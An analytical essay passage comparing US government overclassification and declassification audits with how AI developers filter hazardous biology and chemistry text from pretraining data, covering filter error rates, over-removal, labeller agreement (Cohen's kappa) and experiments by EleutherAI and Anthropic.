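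Li and colleagues deliberately chose fairly harmless questions, so a question's place on this list does not show that anyone could do harm with the answer. Proxy questions are good for measuring whether a filter has removed a subject, but less suitable for deciding which text to remove. EleutherAI used the subject list for that second purpose. It had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected, and made its word list from those terms. Its first-stage filter therefore flags a document for sharing vocabulary with papers on the listed subjects. EleutherAI acknowledged that real developers would need precise boundaries and that drawing them usually leaves gray areas that people can exploit, but wrote, "We do not confront this challenge here."

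Evo 2, which Garyk Brixi and colleagues at the Arc Institute and elsewhere released in 2025, learns from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The rule is simple to apply because biologists usually know what kind of organism a virus infects. But it excludes viruses of tomatoes and mushrooms along with those that infect people, and it does not cover bacteria that cause disease. The model did poorly on the excluded viruses, as its developers intended, though other researchers have since restored some of this ability by fine-tuning. Like the Congress of 1946, the developers chose a broad category they could define instead of a narrower one they might have gotten wrong.

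Developers do apply a marginal test when they decide how to release a finished model. EleutherAI quotes Anthropic as explaining that it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce such weapons. It also quotes Google DeepMind's warning that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a critical capability level, which EleutherAI describes as a threshold for "harmful novice uplift". *Uplift* is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they could do without it, so it corresponds to p₁ − p₀.

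This test is harder to build into a filter, because a filter classifier scores each document alone. Suppose ten pages in a corpus explain the same hazardous step. Deleting one page would achieve almost nothing, because the model could learn the step from the other nine. A developer who applied the marginal test page by page would therefore keep all ten. To avoid this, the developer has to either judge the step once for all ten pages, much as officials judge a fact when they write a classification guide, or measure the uplift from the trained model.

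No page copied from the public web would meet Corson's fourth criterion, because the developer is never its only source. A developer who applied the criterion strictly would filter only unpublished data. The case for filtering public text therefore has to rest on the help a model gives people in using it.

### Three documents under three tests

The examples here are a university textbook on virology, a published paper on what makes a respiratory virus more transmissible, and a history, based on interviews and archives, of a state biological weapons program. For the categorical test, the withheld field is taken to be the six WMDP subjects.

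| Document | Categorical test | Damage test | Marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology textbook | Withhold the chapters on listed subjects, or the whole book if the filter deletes entire documents | Keep | Keep |
| Transmissibility paper | Withhold | Disputed; perhaps withhold the methods and keep the conclusions | Keep, unless a model would make the methods much easier to use |
| History of a weapons program | Withhold | Keep, except for passages with technical details | Keep what other books already report, and check new details from the archives |

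The textbook is the easiest case. Students around the world own copies, and an official would struggle to point to a specific page and say what damage it might do. Only the categorical test counts against it, because its subject overlaps with the list.

The damage and marginal tests can give different results for the transmissibility paper. A reader can describe a terrible outcome, but the journal has already given the methods to every potential attacker who subscribes. The advisory board's divided vote on Fouchier's paper suggests that experts who carefully read the same manuscript will still disagree. A developer should not expect a filter classifier to find a correct answer that the experts could not.

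The history is likely to set off a word filter because it mentions weapons and pathogens on almost every page, though most of it may concern politics, budgets and the people involved. But a historian might also report which technical approaches failed and which succeeded. Warren's remark about blind alleys applies to those passages, which could save a weapons maker more time than anything in the textbook, even though they read as narrative. A reviewer who knew the field could find and remove those few pages and keep the rest.

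Such reviewers are too scarce to read a whole corpus, but a developer could ask them to write the equivalent of a classification guide that notes the damage each fact could do. The reviewers could leave out any fact that a novice could easily find and use without the model. A categorical rule would still make sense where the possible harm is extreme and nobody can draw a finer line, as may be true of the genomes of viruses that infect people. Warren's disparity of risk is a better argument for a broad rule here than it was in 1979, because removing a harmless page from the training data does not stop anyone from reading it.

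## Overclassification and the removal of harmless data

A broad rule has little downside only if nobody needs the harmless material it catches. Governments have argued for decades about how much harmless material their rules keep secret. *Overclassification* is marking information secret, or too highly secret, when it does not meet the official test. The AI counterpart is *over-removal*, when a filter deletes harmless or useful text. Both are hard to count because someone has to judge the same material again, usually with no better definition of harm than the first time.

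### Estimates from none to three-quarters

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) inspected 2,115 classified documents about the conflict and found one clear-cut case of overclassification, according to its *1991 Report to the President* (1992). Inspectors read 1,461 documents at two military headquarters, Central Command and Special Operations Command, and found no overclassification.

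Officials who worked with secrets have given much higher figures. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classification was unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said the same year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read for the commission should not have been secret.

Chance cannot explain the gap. If half of the 1,461 documents had been needlessly secret, the inspectors should have found about 730. More likely, they were counting something narrower than Haave and Kean meant. ISOO called a case *clear-cut* if the information did not meet the standard for secrecy, *questionable* if it was debatable whether the information met the standard but secrecy seemed unnecessary, and *partial* if only some passages were needlessly secret. A document marked Top Secret that deserved only Secret was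 *overgraded*. Someone who says that half of all secrecy is needless may well be including all four categories.

The choice of documents also mattered, because military staff had written these while planning or fighting a war, when much of what they wrote really was sensitive. ISOO also inspected 8,418 documents on other subjects that year and described the clear-cut overclassification among them as "particularly disturbing".

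Two careful readers could disagree about the same documents, even when using the same categories, because the standard is so loose. Aftergood (2013) pointed out in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* that President Richard Nixon's 1972 order gave examples of damage that would justify a Top Secret marking, such as armed hostilities against the United States, but later orders have been less specific. A 2008 study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found no common understanding of what counted as "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage".

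The size of the intelligence budget is a good example. A Senate committee concluded in 1976 that publishing the annual total would not damage national security. The director of central intelligence disclosed it in 1997, after Aftergood sued for it, and again in 1998. When Aftergood sued for the 1999 figures, the director, George Tenet, swore that releasing them could reasonably be expected to cause damage, and a federal court accepted this. The government next published a total in 2007, and then did so routinely.

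An inspector who checked the 1999 decision against the rules would probably have approved it, since the responsible official had described the damage. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considered the secrecy illegitimate and noted that the government had no way to find out what fraction of its other secrets were also illegitimate. In the archive audit described earlier, trained officials were clearly right to withhold records only 64 percent of the time. That result falls between the extremes, but the audit covered only old records.

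### What the yearly counts can show

ISOO also asked agencies how many classification decisions they made each year, and critics often cited a rising total as evidence of overclassification. The table gives figures for selected years from ISOO's reports, including its *FY 1988 Report to the President* and its *Report to the President* for 1998 and for 2016.

| Year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
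|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2,508,693 | 7.9 million |
| 1991 | 511,868 | 6.6 million |
| 1998 | 137,005 | 7.2 million |
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15.3 million |
| 2011 | over 127,000 | over 92 million |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |

Over these years, original decisions fell by 98 percent and derivative decisions rose sevenfold. The number of original decisions in 2016 was the lowest ever reported, according to Aftergood's *Number of New Secrets in 2016 At New Low* (2017).

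Some of the fall came only from a change in how decisions were counted. From 1989 the Defense Department sampled its documents better and learned to tell original decisions from derivative ones, so it reported far fewer original decisions. The State Department treated all its decisions as original, so it accounted for 192,393 of the 511,868 original decisions reported in 1991. FAS (2016) described the totals as estimates and reported that the State Department's inspector general had questioned the department's figures.

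The derivative totals are no more reliable. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes an inspection in which one agency said it had created hundreds of classified documents. Most turned out to be email replies or forwards.

Even accurate totals would not show how much information was overclassified. ISOO noted in its *Report to the President 2004* that the recent increase in classification had coincided with wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and with technology that let officials produce more documents of all kinds. It could not say how much of the increase was overclassification. The later fall is just as ambiguous, because agencies may have created fewer needless secrets, fewer necessary ones, or both.

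### What an appeals panel releases

Reversals on appeal are better evidence because somebody reads the documents. The final appeal against an agency's refusal to declassify goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), described earlier. The 2017 figures here come from Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), and the rest come from ISOO.

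| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 566 | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| 2004 only | 159 | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| 1996–2016 | 2,597 | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| 2016 only | 190 | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| 2017 only | from 50 appeals | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 2024 only | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Over its first twenty years, the panel released at least part of nearly three documents in four. These documents are not a random sample, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of all secrets are needless. Historians and journalists choose what to request, and they have little reason to pursue a document that is dull or obviously sensitive. The panel cannot hear every appeal, so it also chooses among them, partly by whether a case raises something new.

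Other features of the sample push the rate down. Agencies have usually reviewed a document before it reaches the panel, and in 2004 they released all or part of more than 91 percent of the pages people requested. The panel therefore sees mainly the material that the agencies were most reluctant to release.

A single case or a change in the ages of the documents can also change a year's result. The panel upheld most decisions in 2004, when most of the documents were less than 25 years old and a looser standard for secrecy applied. In 2016, one appeal accounted for 77 of the 102 documents the panel kept secret. Without that appeal, the panel would have upheld only 22 percent. In 2024, the panel released documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961, which an agency had withheld in full. That decision shows that the secrecy had lasted too long, but the original classification may have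 been correct.

Cleared employees can also challenge markings internally, and they made 954 formal challenges in 2016, about one for every 58,000 derivative decisions. Agencies rejected 684, accepted 167 at least in part, and left the rest open. Insiders presumably win less often than outsiders because their own agency decides the challenge and the information is newer. The record as a whole is good evidence that agencies withhold more than an interagency panel thinks necessary, but it can't be used to estimate the overall rate of overclassification.

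### Why officials choose secrecy when in doubt

The Brennan Center argues that officials overclassify because they fear blame for disclosure but not for needless secrecy. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report supports this explanation. It concluded that security requirements "nurture overclassification" and noted that people who shared information risked criminal, civil and administrative penalties but received few rewards.

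A small calculation gives an idea of how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an official thinks that information has a probability q of being harmful. Let L be the personal cost of blame for releasing something harmful, and S the personal cost of blame for needless secrecy. Secrecy is the safer choice for the official when

q × L > (1 − q) × S, or equivalently q > S / (S + L)

If L is 99 times as large as S, a self-interested official will classify anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. But the executive order requires officials in significant doubt to leave information unclassified.

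Agencies could impose stronger consequences on people who classify information needlessly. The executive order allows agencies to punish improper classification and requires them to evaluate staff on how they designate and manage classified information. In 2016, only 39 percent of agencies told ISOO that they evaluated all covered staff this way. At one agency that ISOO inspected, only 2 percent of covered employees had evaluations that included this item. Two others evaluated how well people managed secrets but not how well they decided what to classify.

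Overclassification mostly harms people other than those who do it. In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that excessive secrecy can leave policymakers poorly informed, let the government escape accountability and keep the public out of informed debate. The 9/11 Commission found that the failure to share information contributed to the government's failure to stop the attacks, though it could not say that sharing more would have prevented them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) noted that troops may fire on friendly forces when they lack information that their own side has kept secret.

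Reviews have repeatedly raised the problem of overclassification since the 1950s, with little lasting effect. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, again chose it as a priority in 2025, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Overclassification may persist because hardly anyone faces consequences for it, even though it is widely condemned.

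For a developer setting a filter's threshold, L is the loss from releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon, and S is the commercial cost of making the model worse, which can be large. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observed that limiting a capability can hinder commercial aims, citing coding skill, which customers value but which is also useful for cyberattacks.

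Still, S includes only losses that the developer notices. When few customers ask about a subject and no test covers it, the developer has much the same incentive as the official.

### How rare hazards multiply honest mistakes

Bad incentives aren't necessary for over-removal. In the earlier example of a million documents, most of the deleted ones were harmless simply because hazardous documents were rare. Now imagine a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size of EleutherAI's, of which 0.1 percent are hazardous. A filter classifier reads them all and is right 95 percent of the time on each kind:

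- Hazardous documents removed: 400,000 × 0.95 = 380,000
- Harmless documents removed: 399,600,000 × 0.05 = 19,980,000
- Share of removals that are correct: 380,000 / 20,360,000 ≈ 1.9%

The filter deletes about 53 harmless documents for every hazardous one, and still misses 20,000 hazardous documents.

A second stage can greatly reduce the number of harmless documents removed. Suppose another classifier, also right 95 percent of the time, reads only the 20.36 million documents that the first one flagged, and the filter deletes only those that both flag. If their mistakes are independent, the second classifier flags 361,000 hazardous documents and 999,000 harmless ones. About 27 percent of removals are then correct, but the second classifier misses another 19,000 hazardous documents.

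That is an optimistic case, because if one classifier wrongly flags a paper on vaccine trials, another that learned from similar examples may well do the same. The third row of the table below shows the results if the second classifier can clear only half of the harmless documents it receives. The fourth row is for an arrangement that takes less compute and is similar to EleutherAI's. A word search flags 95 percent of hazardous documents and 10 percent of harmless ones, and a classifier that makes independent mistakes then checks the flagged documents.

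| Arrangement | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 380,000 | 19,980,000 | 1.9% |
| Two classifiers, independent mistakes | 361,000 | 999,000 | 26.5% |
| Two classifiers, similar mistakes | 361,000 | 9,990,000 | 3.5% |
| Word search, then one classifier | 361,000 | 1,998,000 | 15.3% |

A filter that wrongly removes 999,000 harmless documents from a corpus of 400 million deletes only about 0.25 percent of the corpus, but most of its mistakes fall on text that resembles its target. If the corpus has 12 million harmless documents about biology, and nearly all the mistakes fall among them, the filter has deleted about 8 percent of the harmless biology documents.

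The same arithmetic applies to estimates of overclassification. Suppose that 5 percent of the documents officials consider need protection, and that officials judge each kind of document correctly 95 percent of the time. Exactly half of the documents they classify will then be harmless. Haave's estimate could therefore be right even if no official had a motive to classify too much, so a high rate of needless secrecy does not by itself prove that blame is the cause. That claim has to rest on the evidence about evaluations and penalties.

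### What Anthropic found, and what it decided

A developer cares more about what the model can no longer do than about how many documents were deleted. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They reported a margin of 0.4 points for each score, so the reduction was probably real, though small.

Chen and colleagues chose the filter's threshold, 0.939, after comparing the damage at different settings. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, while the effect on mathematics was too erratic to interpret. They also read samples of the flagged documents and judged that these contained the kind of material they wanted to remove. This suggests that their filter did far better than 1.9 percent, but they did not say how many documents they read or what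 share of the corpus the filter deleted.

These results looked encouraging, but in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company did not think filtering was the right defense against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei wrote that more research might have improved those results, but that improving them would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

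Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models learned to do their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen a user's requests and the model's answers, partly because it could update them quickly.

The two accounts may not conflict. Chen and colleagues removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that is only about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release could reasonably call that a small effect. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's later experiments went worse or the company wanted more than filtering could deliver.

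Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers behind EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's explanation but asked for the evidence. He wanted to know whether Anthropic filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, whether it trained the models or extrapolated from simpler experiments, and whether it tested textbook knowledge or practical tasks. He also asked how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability.

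O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the deleted text. In the EleutherAI project, replacing deleted text with extra copies of general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored close to chance on the hazardous questions, with no notable loss on a standard biology test. Chen and colleagues had also kept the amount of text constant, but they drew on a larger pool of general data and did not mention choosing biology in particular.

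This detail could explain some of the disagreement. If a filter deletes a million biology documents and the developer replaces them with recipes and football reports, the model trains on less biology overall. Replacing them with other biology documents keeps the total about the same but cannot restore the particular facts that the filter deleted. For example, a model will not learn how to design a vaccine by training on twice as much botany.

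O'Brien conceded that simple filters would struggle to remove a narrow subject precisely, and that both tests have many limitations. But the trade-off is different for open-weight models, whose developers cannot fall back on screening as Anthropic does. They may have to accept some loss of scientific knowledge in exchange for protection built into the model. Anthropic has probably tried filtering on more capable models than EleutherAI could afford to train, but other researchers can check only EleutherAI's results.

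### Broad targets and narrow ones

Other reviews support part of Wei's account. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities more effectively when developers remove a broad domain of knowledge than when they target a narrower behavior. Six months later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concluded that removing whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards into a model, but that removing niche scientific topics, or text that encourages simpler tendencies such as rudeness, does not.

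If this is right, developers cannot simply copy the remedy that reformers usually propose for overclassification, which is to classify less and choose more carefully. According to the National Archives, ISOO used its report for 2017 to call for more precise and less permissive classification decisions. A narrower secrecy rule can protect a secret as well as a broad one if it covers the right facts, but a narrower filter may spare more useful text and still leave the model with much of the ability that the developer wanted to remove.

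So the choice is often between a filter that deletes too much and one that achieves too little. The evidence for this is still limited to a few experiments that used different subjects, models and tests, and the negative results may partly reflect crude filters. EleutherAI's model kept most of its general biology knowledge after losing the hazardous kind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two can never be separated.

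### Whose text the filters remove

Science tests would not reveal damage to other subjects. Bengio and colleagues warn that cultural bias can affect what a filter removes, and that whether text is harmful depends on its context. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for such bias. The filters were designed to remove hate speech, toxic language or sexual material, and the researchers ran them on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

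One of the filters deletes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual words, regardless of context. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, this list caught 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned people who were not transgender. It caught 61 percent of those about women and 47 percent of those about men. But a list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about others, because it did not include the relevant vocabulary.

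Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters had flagged. One of these sentences described how doctors scrape and examine a wart, and a student wanted to keep it for people with the condition.

The filters' real error rate could be quite different, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Their sample, like ISCAP's, therefore contains more disputed cases than usual. The students also disagreed about 15 percent of the time. Besides removing harmless text, the filters let through much that other programs classified as harmful, including 2,948 sentences that one program flagged as toxic or demeaning.

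None of the four targets weapons, so we cannot use the audit to estimate how often a biology filter is wrong. It is more useful as evidence about incentives. A developer who tested a model only on science, code and general knowledge would probably not notice that it had been trained on less text about transgender people. The people who lose most from the filter have no easy way to find out, let alone complain, and neither do citizens whose government keeps a harmless document secret.

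### Whether the deleted text was worth keeping

Over-removal would matter less if most of the deleted text were worthless. Developers have long assumed that badly written web pages are, and routinely discard most of Common Crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this assumption by training models of different sizes on each of five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens. The mildest filter kept about half of the sample, and the strictest kept 2.1 percent.

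The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained for long enough, learned more from the unfiltered sample than from any filtered version. Large models also benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that such pages still contain some information. A model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are related if they appear together in a shuffled sentence.

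Their experiments trained models repeatedly on small samples, and they measured how well a model predicts text, not how useful it is. Their filters also removed far more text than a hazard filter would. EleutherAI's strict filter deleted about 8 percent of the corpus, so it probably harmed the model much less overall, even if the loss in biology was greater. Still, the result suggests that harmless text becomes more valuable as developers train larger models and run short of new data. Wrongly deleting a page may therefore do more harm to later models than to earlier ones.

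Hazardous text could become more useful to a model in the same way. If a large model can learn something from a page of scrambled words, it may also learn from the damaged, partial or badly written hazardous pages that a filter misses. A developer who lowers the filter's threshold in response will catch more of these pages but also delete even more harmless text.

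## Inconsistent labels

Any error rate for a filter assumes that somebody knows which documents are really hazardous. Developers rely on labels for this, and the people or programs that supply the labels can be wrong or disagree. Governments have labelled documents for much longer, and their auditors have often checked the results. But accounts of these audits tend to run together three problems with different causes:

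- A *marking error* is a mistake in the label itself, such as a missing date. The decision to classify may still have been right.
- In a *reviewer disagreement*, two people apply the same rules to the same text and reach different decisions.
- With *conflicting guides*, two offices follow different written instructions. Each can mark a fact correctly by its own guide and still contradict the other.

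Proofreading can correct a missing date, but it won't make two reviewers interpret "serious damage" the same way. Better training might, but their office could still interpret the term differently from another office.

### What the audits count

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had two analysts independently check 111 classified documents for its report *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006). The documents came from five offices under the Secretary of Defense. Using a 16-item checklist, the analysts found at least one marking error in 93 documents, or 84 percent, and 213 errors altogether. In 42 percent of the documents, the writer had not properly identified the sources of the classified information, and 25 percent had faulty declassification instructions.

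GAO also questioned the classification decisions in 29 documents, or 26 percent. Most often, in 16 cases, it doubted that everything marked as classified met the criteria. In ten cases, similar information was marked differently within the same document. The offices replied about 17 of the 29 documents. GAO had questioned whether some of the information in 13 of these needed to be classified. The offices conceded that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three, so they presumably stood by the other four. GAO could not draw a random sample because nobody knew how many classified documents the department held, so these percentages apply only to the five offices.

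Later audits also found that faulty markings were more common than doubtful decisions. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) found discrepancies in 70 percent of 220 Defense Department documents, but only 23, about 10 percent, were misclassified or overclassified. Every email the inspectors reviewed had an error in its marking or classification. They partly blamed software that fills in a default marking, which a busy writer can accept without thinking. One template marked its contents Secret even when the writer had nothing significant to report.

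The DOJ Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation* (2013) found 357 marking errors in 141 documents but no sign of widespread misclassification, Courthouse News reported. All thirteen inspectors general who checked their own agencies for such problems that year found discrepancies in derivative classification, but only five found overclassification, according to CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019). In 2008, the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed more than 1,000 documents and questioned the classification of over a quarter of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* (2009).

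Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' Project on Government Secrecy, objected that the 2013 audits focused on the wrong errors. He told Courthouse News that the root of the problem was "mistakes in judgment about what to classify." His examples included Justice Department legal memoranda and opinions of the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Officials may have marked these correctly, he argued, but good public policy would require releasing them at least in part. The federation's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* makes the same complaint about the Defense audit, arguing that the inspector general mostly examined how officials classify and neglected what they classify and why.

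The objection holds for the headline figures, since marking errors don't show whether a document contains anything worth hiding. It holds less well for GAO's 29 documents, because the analysts checked whether the information met the criteria. But even they had no way to object to a secret that met the loose standard of damage and served no good purpose. Similarly, an AI developer who checks only whether labellers followed their instructions won't notice if the instructions describe the wrong text.

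### One document, several reviewers

Reviewers' judgments are easier to compare when several of them have worked on the same page. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents, published examples from its files. One is a memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide, which four reviewers handled over twelve years:

| Year | What the reviewer withheld |
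|---|---|
| 2001 | Nothing |
| 2003 | The final paragraph, for national security |
| 2007 | A passage on the first page that doubted the size of the death toll, as a privileged internal communication |
| 2012 | The final paragraph again, for national security |

The 2007 reviewer released the paragraph that the 2003 reviewer had withheld, and the 2012 reviewer reversed both 2007 decisions. Anyone with the 2001 copy could read everything the later reviewers were trying to protect.

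A single reviewer can also be inconsistent. An official on the National Security Council staff reviewed an early White House email twice within weeks and deleted different passages each time. He classified the deleted passages as Secret both times. The government released a biographical sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in full in 1999. Four years later, reviewers removed, among other things, a mention of his fondness for pisco sours.

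The archive has published hundreds of such cases, but it searched for them specifically and has no count of the documents that reviewers treated the same way twice. The examples show that trained officials disagree about identical text, and that time and changing circumstances do not always explain why. To measure how often they disagree, researchers have to have several reviewers judge the same ordinary documents independently.

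### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to report such an experiment is the percentage of documents on which the reviewers agreed. This is misleading when sensitive documents are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 documents and flag 100 of them as hazardous, and that 60 documents are on both lists:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
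| First reviewer flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First reviewer clears | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 documents, or 92 percent. But most of that agreement is about documents that neither would ever flag. If each had flagged 100 documents at random, they would still be expected to agree 82 percent of the time:

(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

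κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this example, the reviewers' agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect. Of the 140 documents that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 60.

Kappa depends on how common flagged documents are. If each reviewer had flagged half of the documents and they still agreed on 92 percent, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa would have been 0.84. Ranking two groups of reviewers by kappa is therefore risky if one group read mostly harmless web pages and the other read mostly difficult cases.

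*Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment of this kind on British government records. Seventeen assessors, twelve of them experienced reviewers from government departments, read 1,111 records and decided whether each should stay closed because it contained personal information or material that could harm international relations. Two assessors judged 150 of the records, with a kappa of 0.55, almost the same as in the invented example. Four assessors judged another 50, and a version of kappa for larger groups was 0.44. McDonald and colleagues called this moderate agreement and noted that nobody knew the figure for ordinary reviews, in which only one person usually reads each record.

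People who label text for AI filters have had similar difficulty. The two linguistics students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues agreed 85 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 percent agreement. They would probably have agreed more often on a sample with fewer disputed sentences.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports better agreement. The researchers used a language model to find about 50,000 pages that might be harmful among a million random web pages, and specialists then labelled documents from this group by hand. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The researchers had first written a detailed list of harms, covering subjects such as hate and violence, which may have helped. But the text was also different, so the comparison cannot show whether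 clearer instructions produced the improvement.

### When the guides conflict

People in one office may agree on how to classify information and still disagree with another office. More than 60 percent of the derivative classifiers the DoD Inspector General asked had seen similar information classified at different levels. To be safe, most of them used the higher level in their own documents, although the executive order requires the lower level in doubtful cases. The next writer may then copy the higher marking.

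A developer who combines two sets of hazard labels is similarly tempted to delete everything that either reviewer flagged. In the example of 1,000 documents, each reviewer alone would delete 100. Combining their labels this way would raise the total to 140, though neither reviewer had become stricter.

Labels conflict partly because people use different or outdated guides. The Defense Department's central library held about 1,400 classification guides in 2005, while 17 of the organizations that GAO examined reported having 2,234. Sixteen years after GAO's audit, the department's inspector general again warned that poor guides could lead programs to classify similar information differently, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022). People also keep following their old rules after they change jobs. An FBI official who had wrongly classified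 a terrorist watch list told the Justice Department's auditors that he was following the practice of another intelligence agency.

Outsiders often can't tell whether two agencies have different rules or one has forgotten what is public. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly proposed that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The State Department published his full message in 1996, but Defense Department reviewers blacked out the missiles' location in 2009. Unredacted (2014) described a case in which Defense reviewers withheld most of a 1961 memorandum by Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that the State Department had already published. The Defense Department had itself declassified the memorandum years earlier, so a conflict between the two departments' guides cannot explain the mistake.

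AI researchers encounter conflicting labelling guides when they combine collections of labelled text. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes this as a basic obstacle to merging hate speech collections, because each project gave its labellers its own definition. Labellers within a project also disagree with each other. A program trained on the merged collection learns from both kinds of inconsistency, and more labellers would help only with the disagreements within each project.

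### Teaching software to classify cables

Another way to check consistency is to test whether software can predict officials' decisions. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, did this with 981,083 diplomatic cables that the State Department sent between 1973 and 1978. Each cable had one of four original labels: Unclassified, Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret. The researchers gave the software each cable's text, subject, keywords, sender and recipient, and a few other details that would have been available before the cable was sent. They trained it on some of the cables and tested it on the rest.

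The software combined the votes of seven statistical methods. The table gives its results for different definitions of a secret. Kappa measures agreement between the software and the original labels, and is calculated from the figures Souza and colleagues published.

| Labels to find | Labels to tell them from | Accuracy | Share of target cables found | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential, Secret | Unclassified | 87% | 90% | 0.72 |
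| Confidential, Secret | Unclassified, Limited Official Use | 87% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Secret | All the others | 97% | 62% | 0.68 |
| Confidential, Secret | Unclassified only | 93% | 92% | 0.86 |

The third row has the highest accuracy and the lowest kappa. Only about 6 percent of the cables were Secret, so a program that never used that label would have been right 94 percent of the time.

For the last row, the researchers left out the cables marked Limited Official Use, and the results improved considerably. Presidential orders defined Secret and Confidential but not Limited Official Use, and the software could not reliably learn a distinction that officials had never had to define.

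On the whole, these labels were far from random. Officials classified cables about arms negotiations and military matters much more often than cables about music or meat. But software can learn officials' bad habits as easily as their good ones. If diplomats had needlessly classified every cable about a particular conference, the software would have learned to do the same, and its score would have risen.

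The researchers read the cables on which the software and the human label disagreed. Among the cables labeled unclassified that the software most strongly expected to be classified, they found hundreds with a wrong label in the database. One reported on Japanese sensitivity about American inspections of nuclear facilities, and its text showed that it had been Confidential. Other cables had arrived at the State Department as Secret and been sent out again as unclassified. In other cases, the original decision not to classify the cable looked wrong. One such cable repeated what a confidential informant in Cyprus had said about the kidnapping of the president's son. Experts with clearances told the researchers that such cables would have been highly sensitive at the time.

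These are a mix of marking errors and poor judgment, and all of them counted as the software's mistakes. The software also made real mistakes because it lacked context. A Secret cable from Cairo about hotel reservations for two visitors looks harmless to anyone who does not know why they were traveling.

Souza and colleagues concluded that software trained on such labels cannot be more accurate than the labels are consistent. They could not determine how consistent the labels were, because the US government had never published a controlled test of whether its officials agree on them. They recommended running such tests and using software that would fill in the predicted level and require the writer to override it if necessary. The Defense inspectors' experience with default markings in email is a reason to be careful with such software.

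### From marked paragraphs to filtered tokens

Some disagreement about a document arises because only part of it is sensitive. *Portion marking* deals with this by giving each paragraph, heading or table its own label, such as (U) for unclassified or (S) for Secret. The whole document takes the highest level of any portion, but an official can still see which paragraphs are harmless to release. But the writer has to make many more decisions. Errors in portion marking were among the most common that GAO found, and 68 percent of the people who answered the DoD Inspector General were concerned about how consistently their colleagues applied these labels.

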